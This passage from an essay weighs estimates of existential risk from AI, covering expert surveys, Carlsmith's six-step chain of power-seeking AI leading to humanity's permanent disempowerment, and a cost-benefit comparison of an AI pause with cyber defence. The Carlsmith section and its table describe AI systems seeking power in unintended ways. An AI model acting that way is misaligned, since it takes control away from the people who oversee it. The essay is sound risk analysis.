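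The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They randomly gave people different versions of the question about extinction. The median estimate was 5% for AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, but 10% when the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Mentioning a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine, as a detailed scenario can.

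Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% for the full automation of every occupation until 2116. Narayanan and Kapoor note that critics of the survey also worry about nonresponse bias. The survey is good evidence of what its 2,778 respondents say, but most of them have no more experience of superintelligent AI than anyone else.

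The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave much more of his reasoning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote in 2021. He split the route to a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and pursue goals | 65% |
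| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's steps gives about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to over 10%. If a reader thinks each step is only two-thirds as likely as he did, the result falls to about 0.5%. Splitting the estimate into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree and which steps evidence can inform. Progress in AI is direct evidence about the first step, and researchers can learn about the third and fourth by testing whether existing systems seek power in unintended ways.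 The fifth step, like Millett and Snyder-Beattie's one in ten thousand, is hard to check because smaller events don't show how often a disaster would grow to that scale.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates used a similar chain but gave each step a range of probabilities taken from people's opinions. His best estimate was about 1.6%, and he thought the risk was more likely than not below 3%. He argues that the mean is misleading when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, because a few high values dominate it.

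For many decisions, though, the mean is the right number. Suppose somebody thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The geometric mean, a typical middle value, is 1%, but her overall probability of a catastrophe is the ordinary mean, about 5%. She should use that to decide how much protection is worth buying. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range by rewarding them for giving the mean. This may make a forecast higher than the forecaster's typical guess, but it doesn't exaggerate the risk as she sees it.

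More recent models deal with narrower harms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, divides nine kinds of cyberattack into steps. Human experts in a Delphi study, along with language models simulating experts, estimated how much AI systems with given test scores would help an attacker. Simulations then combined these estimates. Such models can draw on records of real attacks, and their predictions can be tested within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's performance and economic effects for similar reasons.

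Estimates of extinction from AI are still subjective. The surveys collect opinions, and Carlsmith and Bates organise them. The cyberattack models are the least subjective, but that is because they estimate a different and much smaller harm. A government that wants to know the chance of extinction still has to rely on somebody's judgement about the last steps leading to it.

### When a hundredfold range matters

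Narayanan and Kapoor ask what difference it makes if policymakers believe the risk is 1% instead of 0.01%. The answer depends on the decision, as Baum had argued. Suppose governments value each life saved at $1 million, and an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive.

The first decision concerns a pause in AI development that would cost $1 trillion, including the value lost by delaying AI's benefits, and would be expected to cut the risk by a tenth. The second concerns spending $5 billion to protect hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks. This would prevent $6 billion of ordinary damage and cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a thousandth.

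| | Cost | Benefit if the risk is 0.01% | Benefit if the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in development | $1 trillion | $80 billion | $8 trillion |
| Protection from cyberattacks | $5 billion | $6.8 billion | $86 billion |

The pause is not worthwhile if the risk is 0.01%, but it is well worthwhile at 1%. It breaks even at 0.125%, which lies inside the range. The protection is worth buying at either end of the range, and would be even if the risk were zero. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to look for policies like this, which are worthwhile whether the risk is high or low. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend making society more resilient and reducing uncertainty about the risks.

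But even the second decision can depend on the estimate if money is short. The protection has a net benefit of $1.8 billion at the low end of the range and $81 billion at the high end. If the same $5 billion could buy a pandemic programme with a net benefit of $10 billion, the government would have to decide which end it believes. Beard and colleagues had this problem of priorities in mind.

A wide range of estimates needn't prevent a decision about the pause. If a government thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely, the average is about 0.5%, four times the break-even point of 0.125%. Ord similarly argues that a sceptic who puts the AI risk at one in 100 should still treat it as a global priority. Both his figure and the sceptic's are far above the break-even point. The critics' best reply is that the equal weights are also a guess, and that people who lose their jobs because of the pause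 could reasonably ask for more than a guess.

The tenth is also a guess. Another reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that an estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human action, which gives a clear baseline for judging a policy. AI poses no risk without human action, and companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, so it is hard to say what the risk would be without the policy. If a pause raised the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, it would be a bad choice at both ends of the range.

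The value of future lives can also make the estimate irrelevant. Cremer and Kemp criticise the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculations with 10⁵⁴ possible future people, in which even a tiny reduction in risk outweighs saving a billion lives. If a government counted all those people, it would approve the pause whether the estimated risk was 1%, 0.01% or one in a trillion. Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring risks below some threshold of plausibility, but somebody would then have to judge which risks fall below it.

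To decide on the pause, governments need to know whether the risk is above or below 0.125%, and how the harm of pausing unnecessarily compares with the harm of wrongly not pausing. Experts can say whether they think the evidence favours a risk above or below that threshold and how confident they are, and Cremer and Kemp's assemblies could decide which mistake people would rather risk. A government that refuses to consider any estimate still either pauses or doesn't. If it doesn't, it is acting as though the risk is below 0.125%, or as though people who want a restriction must first prove that the risk is higher.
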